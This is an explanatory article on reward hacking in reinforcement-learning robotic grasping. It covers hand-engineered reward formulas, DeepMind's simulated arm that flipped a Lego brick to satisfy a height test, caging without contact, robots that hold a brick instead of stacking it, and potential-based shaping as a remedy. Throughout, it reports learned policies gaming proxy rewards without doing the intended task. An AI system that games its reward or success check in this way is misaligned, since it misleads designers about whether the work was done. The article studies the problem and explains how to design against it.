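# Reward hacking in robotic grasping with hand-engineered rewards

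## How a robot is trained to grasp, and what reward hacking means

Robotic grasping means getting a robot hand, or the simpler two-fingered gripper on many robot arms, to take hold of an object. One way to teach it is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries out movements, receives a number called the reward after each one, and over many attempts shifts towards the movements that bring higher rewards. Usually a person writes the formula for the reward. The formula can only use things a computer can measure, such as the object's height above the table, and the robot sometimes learns to raise the measurement without grasping anything. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one well-known case, a simulated arm flipped a Lego brick over instead of picking it up.

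### One grasping episode

A DeepMind experiment contains all the basic parts of training a robot to grasp. In *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration*, Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020) put a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper in front of a 20 cm square basket containing a coloured block. Twenty times a second, the controller received an *observation*, which consisted of the positions, velocities and torques of the arm's joints, the force and torque at the wrist, and camera images of the basket. It then output an *action*, five numbers that set the gripper's velocity in three directions, the wrist's turning speed and the speed of the fingers. The *policy*, the function that maps observations to actions, was a neural network. Each action was followed by a reward, which for the lifting task was 1 if the touch sensor registered contact while the gripper was at least 15 cm above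 the basket, and 0 otherwise.

One attempt, from the starting position to the end of the allotted time, is an *episode*. Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, typically a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 as much as an immediate one. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. If two behaviours earn the same return, nothing in this procedure favours the one a person would call a grasp.

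Traditional grasping systems are more predictable because they split the job up. A grasp planner works out where the fingers should go on the object, a motion planner finds a collision-free path for the arm, and then the gripper closes. Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, divide this process into grasp generation and grasp execution. Such a system may drop things, but it only attempts grasps that a program selected. An *end-to-end policy* goes straight from sensor readings to motor commands, with no planner in between. It can therefore learn any movement the arm can physically make, including pushing, tipping and pinning the object against something, and training keeps whichever movement earns the most reward.

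That freedom is also why people want such policies. In *Reaching, Grasping and Re-grasping*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained one policy to control both the movement of a simulated three-fingered hand and its fingers. When the object slipped, the hand backed off, reopened and tried again. In their tests, it recovered a firm grip in under two seconds on average. A planned pipeline would typically have had to start over.

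### What counts as a grasp

In ordinary speech, a robot has grasped an object when its fingers keep holding it while the arm moves or something knocks against the object. Roboticists have a stricter notion, *force closure*, which means that the fingers touch the object in places where they can resist a push or twist from any direction. Both ideas concern what would happen if someone disturbed the object, so a single snapshot is not enough to tell whether the robot has grasped it.

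Hu and colleagues therefore tested their grasps by disturbing them. The robot lifted its hand and had to keep hold of the object for ten seconds, and in a harder version the simulator also pushed the object in random directions. With a stationary object, the policy passed the plain lift in 97% of trials, the test with 12-newton pushes in 90% and the test with 15-newton pushes in 69%. The measured success rate therefore depends on how strong the pushes are. *HANDFUL* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a different precaution with a four-fingered hand that had to hold one object while doing a second task with its free fingers. It ran every episode to its full length and judged success at the last step, so that a momentary grip did not count.

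A ten-second shake test makes a good examination and an awkward reward, since training needs a number many times a second. No single sensor supplies one that means "grasped". Designers fall back on signs that usually accompany a grasp:

- **Distance.** The gripper is close to the object. It can be close and hold nothing.
- **Contact.** *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation in Obstructed Environments* (2020) counts a grasp as soon as both fingers touch the object. Two fingers resting on top of a box would pass.
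- **Height.** The object, or some point on it, is above the table by more than a set amount. Tipping can achieve that too.
- **Finger gap.** Fingers that try to close and stop partway probably have something between them. *Encore* (2026) describes a robot-programming system, ASPIRE, whose instructions include one gripper width that counts as a grasp and another that counts as closing on air. The width alone does not reveal what stopped the fingers, or whether they will keep their hold.

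Which sign a designer picks depends a good deal on what is easy to measure. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, but a real robot has to estimate it, which Hertweck and colleagues say requires camera calibration, object detection and an estimate of the object's pose. In *ManiBox*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2024) worked around this problem by training a first policy in simulation with the true object position as an input. They then trained a second policy to imitate the first using only the rectangles that an image-recognition model draws around objects, which a real robot can obtain.

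### A reward for reaching, touching and lifting

Most hand-engineered grasping rewards combine several of these signs. A simple one, close to the ready-made reward for lifting a cube in the simulation toolkit robosuite, looks like this:

$$r_t = \bigl(1 - \tanh(10\,d_t)\bigr) + 0.25\,c_t + \ell_t$$

The first term rewards reaching. $d_t$ is the distance in metres from the centre of the gripper to the centre of the cube, and $\tanh$ rises smoothly from 0 at zero distance towards 1 at large distances, so the term rises from almost 0 to 1 as the gripper approaches the cube. The second term rewards touching, and $c_t$ is 1 when both fingers are in contact with the cube and 0 otherwise. The third rewards lifting, and $\ell_t$ is 1 when the cube is more than, for example, 4 cm above the table and 0 otherwise. This height test is the *success predicate*, the yes-or-no measurement that stands for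 "the task is done".

| Situation | Reach | Touch | Lift | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 20 cm from the cube | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gripper 10 cm from the cube | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gripper 1 cm off centre, fingers open | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Fingers closed on the cube, cube on the table | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Cube in the air between the fingers | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |

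robosuite's default episode has 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds. Leaving discounting aside, a hand that merely hovers round the cube for the whole episode collects about 900. A hand that has the cube in the air by step 250 and keeps it there collects about 1,690 from the remaining steps alone. Lifting wins, so this reward does favour the intended behaviour over hovering. But hovering is easy and already earns more than half as much.

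Designers choose the weights and conditions of each term by hand to make the intended behavior more likely. In MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, another simulated task, the approach term has a weight of 1.5 and the lift term a weight of 30. The lift term applies only when the cube is above 4 cm and the hand is within 5 cm of it, so the robot gets no lift reward for knocking the cube into the air and away from its hand. *ManiBox* uses a longer formula with ten terms. One rewards open fingers while the hand is still far from the object, another (weight 100) rewards closing them once the grasping force passes 0.5, and another (also 100) rewards raising the object more than 2 cm above its starting height. Two very small penalties discourage jerky or fast motion.

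Designers often add the extra terms because they worry that a policy will stop halfway. *Learning Adaptive Dexterous Grasping from Single Demonstrations* (2025) adds a contact term because a stable grasp needs enough contact between hand and object, and a height term to keep the policy from stopping before it completes the grasp.

### Sparse, shaping and staged rewards

It would seem safer to drop all this and use a *sparse reward*, which is given only when the success predicate is true. Hertweck and colleagues favour it in principle, because a reward that depends only on the outcome does little to bias how the robot achieves it.

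At the start of training, a policy moves more or less at random, so it can earn a reward only by finding the block, gripping it and raising it by accident. If that never happens, every episode has a return of zero, and the algorithm can't distinguish better actions from worse ones. When Hertweck and colleagues trained their simulated arm from camera images on the sparse lifting reward alone, it never learned to lift the block. It learned quickly in a comparison run with extra reward for reaching and grasping, but writing that reward took considerable effort.

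A *shaping reward* is extra reward for apparent progress, such as the reaching term in the formula above. Shaping can speed up training and also steer it away from dead ends. For example, Zhou and Held wanted a gripper to pick up a flat box by an edge that the table initially blocked. They added a penalty that applied while the gripper's target position was partly below the table top. Without this penalty, the gripper was more likely to settle near the target and never get the box into position.

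Shaping has its own danger, which is that the robot may do better by collecting progress payments than by finishing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, warn that a shaping reward can change which policy is optimal unless it is *potential-based*. In that form, which *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses for this reason, the designer assigns every state $s$ a score $\phi(s)$, for instance the closeness of the hand to the cube, and pays only for changes in the score:

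$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode of $T$ steps, with discounting, the intermediate scores cancel and leave $\gamma^{T}\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$. The hand gains reward by approaching, loses it by retreating, and gets no steady reward for hovering. If the final score is fixed at zero, the total depends only on the starting state, so shaping cannot favor one policy over another. The reaching term in the cube formula works differently, giving up to 1 at every step for as long as the hand stays near the cube.

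A *staged reward* divides the task into subtasks and gives more reward for each later one. *Motion Planner Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses three stages for lifting an object out of a box. At any moment, the robot receives the largest of the three stage rewards, which are up to 0.1 for reaching, 0.35 for a grasp, and up to 0.5 for a grasp with the object near its target height. It receives another 150 for success. These types of reward overlap in practice, since a staged reward is usually also a shaping reward, and many designers add a large sparse reward at the end.

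### What counts as reward hacking

All these formulas are *proxy rewards*, which the computer uses as substitutes for the outcome the designer wants. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy without achieving that outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives the same informal account, in which an agent does well by the proxy and badly by the true reward, and formal definitions also exist. Krakovna and colleagues use the broader term *specification gaming* for any behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without producing the intended result, and they count both the reward and the training environment as part of the specification. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, make a similar distinction in their collected cases, separating gamed training signals from broken environmental constraints.

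Hertweck and colleagues saw a clear case of reward hacking while trying to help their robot explore. They added rewards for shifting the average position of the block-coloured pixels in the camera image, expecting that the robot would have to push the block to do this. When enough of the background was the same colour as the block, the robot left the block alone and shifted the average by covering pixels of that colour with its arm and gripper.

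Other failures can look much the same. Hu and colleagues removed the terms of their reward one at a time, and two of the resulting policies kept the hand near the cube but never grasped it. In one case, they had removed the reward for contact, and the fingers formed a cage around the cube without touching it. The remaining terms rewarded the hand for being close to the cube, facing it and, most heavily, enclosing it, while a penalty on the cube's speed made touching it risky. A real grip would have added almost nothing to the score, so this is best read as reward hacking.

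In the other case, Hu and colleagues removed the reward for enclosing the cube, and the hand stayed at a distance with its fingers open. Every point of contact still earned a reward, so a gentle grip would very probably have scored higher than staying back. They explain that random early movements knocked the cube and incurred the speed penalty, and with no enclosure reward to offset it, the hand learned to keep away. This is an *exploration failure*, meaning that training did not find an available behaviour that would have earned more reward. More or better exploration might fix this, whereas in the caging case it would only make the hand better at caging the cube.

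Policies fail through incompetence much more often than through reward hacking. When a push of 8 newtons set the object sliding, the full policy of Hu and colleagues caught and lifted it in 78% of trials, compared with 98% after a push of 5 newtons. The policy had no measurement of the object's speed and could not anticipate where it was going. In the failed trials, it achieved neither the proxy that the reward measured nor the actual goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward, which is the easiest way to distinguish the two kinds of failure. An incompetent policy does badly on both measures, while under reward hacking the reward rises but the success rate does not rise with it.

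Finally, a policy can do something nobody programmed and still do the job. In Zhou and Held's experiment, the gripper pushed a flat box against the wall of its bin, rotated it up off the floor, and then grasped the exposed edge. Zhou and Held had put the box in a bin so that the robot could use the walls, but the reward left the method open and had no term for the wall. The manoeuvre transferred to a physical robot with a success rate of 78%. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum with reward hacks and admit that they have no objective way to separate the two. Whether a solution counts as a hack depends on what the designer wanted, and someone moving fragile boxes might well consider the use of the wall a failure.

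## The Lego brick that was flipped instead of lifted

The flipped Lego brick comes from a DeepMind study of stacking in simulation. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) investigated whether a robot arm could learn to pick up one brick and press it onto another with an amount of practice feasible for real robots. Reward design was only one part of that work, and they mention the flip in a single clause, in a list of mishaps. But they also printed their reward formulas, so we can work out fairly closely how turning a brick over came to count as picking it up.

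### The arm and the task

The simulated arm was modeled on the Jaco, a robot arm made by Kinova that the researchers also had in their laboratory. It had nine joints that could move independently, six in the arm and three in the fingers. Two Duplo bricks, the larger Lego bricks made for small children, lay on the table. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, so the robot had 7.5 seconds to finish.

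At each step, the policy received the angles and speeds of all nine joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distances from the bricks to the *pinch site*, roughly where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. It had no camera. It then set a velocity for every joint. Training took two to three times as many steps without the ready-made distances.

The learning algorithm extended DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains two neural networks, a policy and a critic. The critic estimates the return that will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given situation, and training nudges the policy towards actions with higher estimated returns. The algorithm stores and reuses past experience, and Popov and colleagues saw room to improve this reuse. The original version updated the networks once per step of practice. When they raised this to 40 updates,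 the first successful grasping policies appeared after about 300,000 steps, or 2,000 episodes. They also let 16 simulated robots practise in parallel and share what they learned.

They studied the full task, called Stack, and two parts of it. In Grasp, the robot only had to raise a brick off the table. In StackInHand, the robot started with the brick in its gripper and only had to place it. A sparse reward of 1 for success was enough for each part on its own, because random movement occasionally succeeded. On the full task, a random grasp would have to lead straight into a random stack, which was far too unlikely.

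### The reward for each stage

To bridge the gap, Popov and colleagues wrote a staged reward. Its most detailed version works like this, with brick 1 as the brick to pick up and brick 2 as the one to stack it on:

| State of the task | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hand away from brick 1 | 0 to 0.125, rising as the hand approaches |
| Pinch site inside a small box around brick 1 | 0.125 |
| Brick 1 more than 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as brick 1 approaches its place on brick 2 |
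| Brick 1 stacked on brick 2 | 1 |

At every step, the robot receives only the reward for the most advanced stage it has reached, for as long as it stays there. The two parts of the reward that vary with distance both use the formula $1 - \tanh^2(w\,d)$, where $d$ is the remaining distance and $w$ is a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls as $d$ increases.

The third row is the grasping stage. Its success predicate is one inequality,

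$$b_z > \theta$$

where $b_z$ is the height of brick 1 above the table and $\theta$ is the 3 cm threshold. The formula contains nothing about fingers, contact or which way up the brick is. Popov and colleagues justified this with a physical claim: a brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

That is a reasonable shortcut, since a brick lying on a table does not rise by itself. But the computer has to use the height of a single point on the brick, and Popov and colleagues report that at some stage of the work they had chosen the wrong one. The robot raised that point by flipping the brick and received the grasping reward.

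### How a flip can pass a height test

The paper does not specify which point it was. In their essay on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues identify it as the bottom face of the brick, which rests on the table at a height of zero when the brick stands normally and is on top when the brick is upside down.

Popov and colleagues give no dimensions for their simulated bricks, so for illustration we assume a brick 4 cm tall, ignoring its studs, and use the 3 cm threshold.

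| Assumed position of the reference point | Height, brick upright | Height, brick upside down | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm above the bottom face | 0.5 cm | 3.5 cm | Flipping the brick passes the test |
| Centre of the brick | 2 cm | 2 cm | Flipping changes nothing |
| 0.5 cm below the top face | 3.5 cm | 0.5 cm | The brick passes before the robot moves |

More generally, if the brick is $H$ tall and the reference point sits $a$ above its base, turning it over moves the point from $a$ to $H - a$. A flip earns the reward whenever

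$$a < \theta < H - a$$

Moving the reference point to the centre removes this particular loophole, because $a$ and $H - a$ are then equal and no threshold can fall between them.

If a real Duplo brick were turned upside down, its bottom face would not reach 3 cm above the table. OrionRobots' *Lego specifications*, a page of measurements for hobbyists, puts the studs of ordinary Lego 8 mm apart and gives the height of a brick as 9.6 mm. A stud adds less than a third of the brick's height. Duplo doubles every dimension, so the bottom face of an upside-down brick resting on its studs is less than 2.6 cm above the table. Either the simulated bricks were taller than real ones, or the threshold was lower when the flip occurred, or the reference point was somewhere else. It could have been on the edge of the base, for example, because one bottom edge rises to about 3.2 cm when a brick two studs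 wide tips onto its side. It is unclear from the published accounts which explanation is correct.

The same measurements suggest that a reward based on the height of the brick's centre could also have been exploited. A Duplo brick four studs long measures about 6.4 cm, so when it stands on one end, its centre is about 3.2 cm high, just above the threshold. A brick propped on top of the other one could also pass. Passing the threshold shows that the arm is holding the brick only if the reference point cannot get that high without the arm's support.

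With a cube, it is much easier to guarantee that the robot can't earn a lifting reward by turning the object over. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, sets the task of lifting a cube by 2 cm and adds a reward of 100 once the cube's centre, which starts 2 cm above the table, is more than 4 cm above it. The centre is at the same height whichever face the cube rests on, and even with the cube balanced on a corner it would only reach about 3.5 cm. The robot could still earn the reward by throwing the cube or wedging it against something.

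### Why the flip was worth doing

Popov and colleagues do not say which rewards they were using when they saw the flip. If they were already using those in the table, a robot that keeps its hand beside the brick for all 150 steps would collect a reward of about 19. One that flips the brick at step 30 and then leaves it alone would collect 30 from the remaining 120 steps, before any extra for being near brick 2. A robot that picks the brick up properly at step 30 and just holds it would get the same 30, but it would have to keep the brick from slipping out of its hand. Flipping the brick is presumably also easier to discover than closing three fingers round it.

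Stacking gives much more reward than flipping. A robot that finishes stacking by step 50 collects 100 over the remaining steps, and Popov and colleagues take an average return above 100 to mean that a policy stacks reliably. A perfect learner would therefore stack the bricks rather than flip one. Flipping was reward hacking with respect to the grasping stage, since the robot collected a grasping reward without grasping. It was also an exploration failure with respect to the whole reward, because training had not found a behaviour that gives over three times as much.

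The flip also makes the next stage harder, because an upside-down brick does not fit onto the studs of the other brick. The robot would have to either turn it upright on the table, which means giving up the grasping reward for a while, or pick it up and turn it in the air.

Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They argue that correct specification becomes more important as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. The Lego brick is weak evidence for this claim, which may well be true in general. Turning a brick over is not intricate, and a better algorithm might have got past the flip to the larger reward for stacking.

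### Conflicting accounts of the reward

Most people who know the story learned it from the 2020 essay, not the paper, and the two differ. The essay describes a reward "for the height of the bottom face of the red block", which suggests that more height meant more reward. It adds that this applied when "it", presumably the robot, was not touching the block. The formulas Popov and colleagues published contain no such condition.

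The first discrepancy came to light when Krakovna and colleagues reposted the essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. A reader asked why the robot had not put the red brick upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised its bottom face even further. Krakovna replied that the reward was a fixed amount for having the bottom face more than 3 cm up and did not grow with height. Balancing the brick upside down on the blue one would have earned the same reward as flipping it on the table, but would have been harder. She agreed that the essay gave the wrong impression and said that she would correct it in a later version. The copy on DeepMind's website still has the original wording.

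Krakovna's version agrees with the paper, which gives a fixed grasping reward of 0.25 once the brick is above a height threshold. The paper's most detailed formula adds as much as 0.25 more, but based on the distance to the stacking position, not on height.

The difference changes what the robot should do after the flip. Take the assumed 4 cm brick again, with the reference point 0.5 cm above its base:

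| Situation | Reward proportional to height (1 per cm) | Fixed reward above 3 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0.5 | 0 |
| Upside down on the table | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Held upright, lowest face 10 cm up | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| Held upside down, lowest face 10 cm up | 13.5 | 0.25 |

With a proportional reward, flipping the brick brings a small reward, but the robot would still get more by picking it up and raising it as far as the arm could reach. If it stopped after flipping, the main cause would be insufficient exploration, and longer training might well have produced a real lift, although probably of an upside-down brick.

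Because the height reward is fixed, flipping the brick already earns all of it. Lifting takes more effort, risks dropping the brick, and delays the reward if it is slower than flipping. More practice at this stage would only produce quicker flips. The remaining incentive to lift is the stacking reward, which the robot can discover only by doing something quite different. A designer who had read only the essay might conclude that the robot needed more time, when the actual reward needed a different reference point for measuring height.

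In the paper's formula for the final stage, brick 1 counts as stacked when a point near its centre lies inside a small box at the right place above brick 2. The formula uses that point's position relative to brick 2, so it still works if brick 2 moves or turns, but it does not include brick 1's orientation. Whether an upside-down brick resting on the studs would have counted depends on the size of the box, which Popov and colleagues do not give. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that would exclude this case by requiring the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They add that a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

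### Which rewards led to stacking

Popov and colleagues do not describe how they fixed the reference point. They mention the flip alongside two other failures. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the robot to hold the brick with a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the robot kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, which is a general problem with staged rewards. They advise great care because a small mistake in a shaping reward can make learning fail completely.

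They then compared four rewards on the full task, training ten policies with each from different random starting values in the networks. The first was the sparse reward of 1 for stacking. The second added the fixed 0.25 for a grasp, and the third added the fixed 0.125 for reaching the brick. The fourth was the complete version with the two sliding parts. They repeated the comparison with some episodes starting with brick 1 already in the gripper.

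| Reward | Both bricks start on the table | Some episodes start with brick 1 in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | Learned nothing | Learned nothing |
| Grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp, very slowly | Some policies learned the full task |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp sooner, then stopped improving | Better results |
| Complete version | Learned the full task | Learned it faster and more reliably |

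The left-hand results show why designers use shaping rewards despite the risks. The robot learned to grasp with the grasping reward, and learned sooner when the reaching reward was added. Without a reward for moving the held brick towards the other one, it got no further, even though stacking would have given four times as much reward per step. A fixed reward for one stage evidently did little to help the robot find the next.

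The complete reward produced reliable stacking in under 10 million steps. Popov and colleagues put that at less than ten hours of practice for 16 robots. They then tested trained policies from 1,000 random starting positions for each task:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Grasp | 99.2% |
| StackInHand | 98.2% |
| Stack | 95.5% |

The paper defines success in Grasp by the height of the brick, the same kind of measurement the robot had exploited by flipping it, and describes no separate test of the grip. If the reference point had still been wrong, flipped bricks would have counted as successes, so the Grasp figure is slightly less informative than it looks. The 95.5% for Stack is stronger evidence that the robot was picking bricks up, since a brick lying upside down on the table is not on top of the other one.

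### Starting from a partly solved task

Popov and colleagues also tried to make the robot less dependent on shaping by changing where episodes began, without changing the reward. If a robot starts with the brick held just above its target, a small random movement may complete the stack and earn the reward. Once the critic has learned that this position is valuable, the robot can learn to reach it from slightly earlier in the task, and so on back towards the beginning. They called these starting points *instructive states*.

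The right-hand column of the comparison shows Popov and colleagues' first attempt, in which they defined the starting states by hand. Episodes began either with both bricks on the table or with one in the gripper, as if just lifted. This was not enough for the sparse reward, which is a little surprising because the robot could learn StackInHand from a sparse reward when it trained on that task alone. They do not explain the result, but a likely reason is the gap between the two kinds of start. When both bricks were on the table, the robot had to reach, close its fingers and lift before it got to a familiar state, and it received no reward for those steps.

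Their second method filled that gap by running a controller that had already learned the task for a random number of steps, from one to the number it normally needed to finish. The new policy then took over from wherever the arm and bricks were. Some episodes therefore began with the hand on its way to the brick, others with the brick in the air, and others with the stack almost complete. Popov and colleagues also shortened the training episodes to 50 steps, but kept the full 150 for testing.

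With these starts, the sparse reward was enough. All ten policies learned the full task within 1 million steps, or less than an hour of practice on 16 robots. The complete shaping reward had needed up to ten times as much practice when every episode began with both bricks on the table.

This approach closes the loophole in the grasping stage by removing the grasping reward. The robot earns nothing for flipping a brick or merely holding one. The test for a finished stack still has to be right, because a policy could exploit a faulty test whatever starting positions were chosen.

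It also requires someone or something that can already do the task. Popov and colleagues used a previously trained controller and suggest that a human demonstrator could take its place on a real robot. They do not say how they trained that controller. In their experiments from ordinary starting positions, only the complete shaping reward produced policies that could stack, so training the controller may have required the same careful reward design. The saving in practice time excludes any practice the first controller needed. This is less of a problem when a person can guide the robot through the movement a few times.

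All of these results come from a simulation in which the policy was given the bricks' exact positions. In 2017, Popov and colleagues reported only preliminary work beyond that, including policies that learned to grasp from camera images and succeeded about 80% of the time. Stacking bricks has since become a standard exercise in simulation, with ready-made tasks as complex as taking apart and rebuilding a stack of five. Researchers have also trained physical arms to stack objects.

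## Staged rewards that pay a robot to hold on rather than finish

In the other two failures in the Lego study, the robot earned its grasping reward by actually picking up the brick, but it then either held on instead of stacking or had a grip unsuitable for stacking. Unlike the flip, these failures came from how the grasping reward compared with the reward for the next stage.

### The robot that would not stack

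Popov and colleagues explain that the robot would stop receiving the grasping reward before it started receiving the stacking reward. They do not explain what caused this gap, but the size of real Duplo bricks suggests a possible cause. A Duplo brick is about 1.9 cm tall without its studs, so when it sits fully on another brick, its centre is about 2.9 cm above the table, just under the 3 cm needed for the grasping reward. If the simulated bricks were that size and the reward used the brick's centre, the robot would lose the grasping reward just before it finished pressing the bricks together. If it dropped the brick, it would lose the reward for much longer.

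Some invented numbers show when stacking is worth the risk. Suppose the robot is holding the brick with 90 steps left and earns 0.25 per step. If it just keeps holding, it collects 22.5. If it tries to stack, suppose it earns nothing for 10 steps while it lowers the brick and lets go. It then succeeds with probability $p$ and earns 1 per step for the remaining 80 steps, or fails and earns nothing more. The attempt is worth $80p$ on average, so it beats holding only if

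$$p > \frac{22.5}{80} \approx 0.28$$

A robot that succeeds in one attempt out of five would therefore earn more by never trying.

In the most detailed version of the reward, a robot that hovers with the brick just above its target earns nearly 0.5 per step. Hovering for 90 steps then brings in about 45, and the break-even probability rises to about 0.56. In general, with $n$ steps left, $k$ steps without reward during the attempt, and a reward of $h$ per step for holding, stacking is worth trying if

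$$p > \frac{h\,n}{n-k}$$

| Steps left | Break-even probability, holding earns 0.25 | Break-even probability, hovering earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.75 | Never worth trying |

A robot that takes a long time to pick up the brick therefore has less reason to stack it. Discounting also reduces the incentive to stack, because the stacking reward comes later. With 90 steps left, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the break-even probability for a robot earning 0.25 from 0.28 to 0.30, and a factor of 0.9 raises it to 0.72.

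The break-even probability of 0.28 is too high if the robot can recover from a failed attempt. Suppose it can pick up a dropped brick within 20 steps and hold it for the last 60. A failure then still earns 15, and the break-even probability falls to about 0.12. Learning to pick the brick up again would make stacking worth trying much earlier in training.

Whether this behaviour is reward hacking depends on how good the robot could become at stacking. The best policies in the study stacked the bricks in 95.5% of trials, far above either break-even point at 90 steps. A robot with that skill would get the most reward by stacking, so failing to learn to stack looks like an exploration failure rather than reward hacking. Early attempts nearly always fail, so the robot learns to avoid them and does not get better at stacking.

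The comparison of starting positions supports this reading, since starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper got some policies past grasping without any change to the reward. But if the bricks were so slippery that no policy could stack them more than a quarter of the time, holding would be the best policy under the invented numbers. Holding would then be reward hacking, and more training would only reinforce it.

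The version of the reward that gave the robot most for hovering was also the only one that taught it to stack when every episode began with both bricks on the table. The likely reason is that $p$ is not fixed. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to the robot's movements. A random movement will almost never stack a brick that is far from its target, but a small one might if the brick is just above it. The extra reward raised the break-even probability, but it also led the robot to hold the brick where a random movement could stack it.

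### A grip that is no use for the next stage

Popov and colleagues point out that the robot can stack the brick only if it has picked it up with a suitable grip. Their grasping reward depended only on the brick's height, not on how the robot held it. They do not describe the unsuitable grip, but fingers curled under the brick, for example, would keep the two bricks apart.

A poor grip also gives the robot more reason to hold on. If it could stack the brick only one time in ten from that grip, its chance of success would be below the break-even point of 0.28. To get a better grip, it would have to put the brick down and give up the grasping reward for a while.

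Foong and colleagues measured how much the choice of grip can affect a robot's next task. They trained nine grasping policies for a simulated four-fingered hand, each with a different combination of fingers and starting pose. All nine grasped well, with an average success rate of 94.7%. For each grip, they then trained a second policy to pick up another object without dropping the first. The best success rates reached in training averaged 78% for the best grip and almost zero for two others. For pushing an object, the averages ranged from 22% to 75%. A reward based only on the first grasp would have been about the same for all nine policies.

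Their own reward was designed to keep some fingers free. It rewarded the fingers chosen for the grasp for being close to the object and penalised the others for pressing on it. When they dropped this distinction and let every finger take part, the success rate for picking up a second object fell from 76.5% to zero. The success rate for pushing fell only from 69.9% to 66.7%, because that task needs fewer free fingers.

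To choose among the nine grips, Foong and colleagues started training a second policy for each, kept the best six, trained those further, kept the best three, and finally chose one. They ranked the grips mainly by success in the second task. This avoids having to describe a suitable grip in the reward, though it requires training many policies. The task was still difficult on a physical hand, where the robot held both objects in only 4 of 15 trials.

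### Rewarding progress only once

The robot that did not stack kept receiving a reward for a stage it had already completed. A designer could instead reward the robot once for reaching that stage and take the reward back if it returned to an earlier stage.

An early bicycle simulation showed the need to take the reward back. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their description in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and gives a simpler version, in which every move has a reward of −1 and every move towards the goal adds 3. Going forward and back again gives a total reward of 1, and the rider can repeat this indefinitely. If the move back also subtracts 3, the round trip gives −2.

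Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method, the potential-based shaping introduced earlier, which rewards only changes in a state's score $\phi(s)$, its *potential*. Over three steps, the scores in between cancel:

$$(\gamma\phi_1 - \phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\phi_2 - \phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\phi_3 - \phi_2) = \gamma^3\phi_3 - \phi_0$$

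If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\phi_0$ remains, whatever the robot does.

The same argument applies from any later point in the episode. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible. With the shaping added, this becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \phi(s)$$

The shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in state $s$, so the best action remains the best. Klassen notes that a matching equation holds for any policy, not only the optimal one. Nearly optimal policies therefore remain nearly optimal after the shaping.

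Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. Whether a reward for every step of holding causes trouble therefore depends on details such as the success rate and the time left. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

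The reaching term in the cube-lifting reward, $1 - \tanh(10d)$, let a hovering gripper collect about 900 over an episode. If the designer uses the same expression as a potential, without discounting, the gripper earns 0.86 for moving from 20 cm away to 1 cm away and nothing for staying there. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses about 0.009 per step while hovering. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction between rewarding a state's current score and rewarding an improvement in that score.

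The method also removes the reason for holding on to the brick. Suppose the designer replaces the grasping reward of 0.25 per step with a potential of 0.25 whenever the robot holds the brick, and sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Without discounting, the robot gains 0.25 when it picks up the brick and loses it by the end, whether it has held on, stacked the brick or dropped it. Once the robot has the brick, holding on adds nothing to its total reward, while trying to stack is still worth $80p$, so the attempt is worthwhile if it has any chance of success.

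The robot still has to discover that stacking earns a reward. The theorem concerns which policies are best, not whether training will find them. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora shows that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of future return. How much the shaping helps therefore depends on how good the potentials are.

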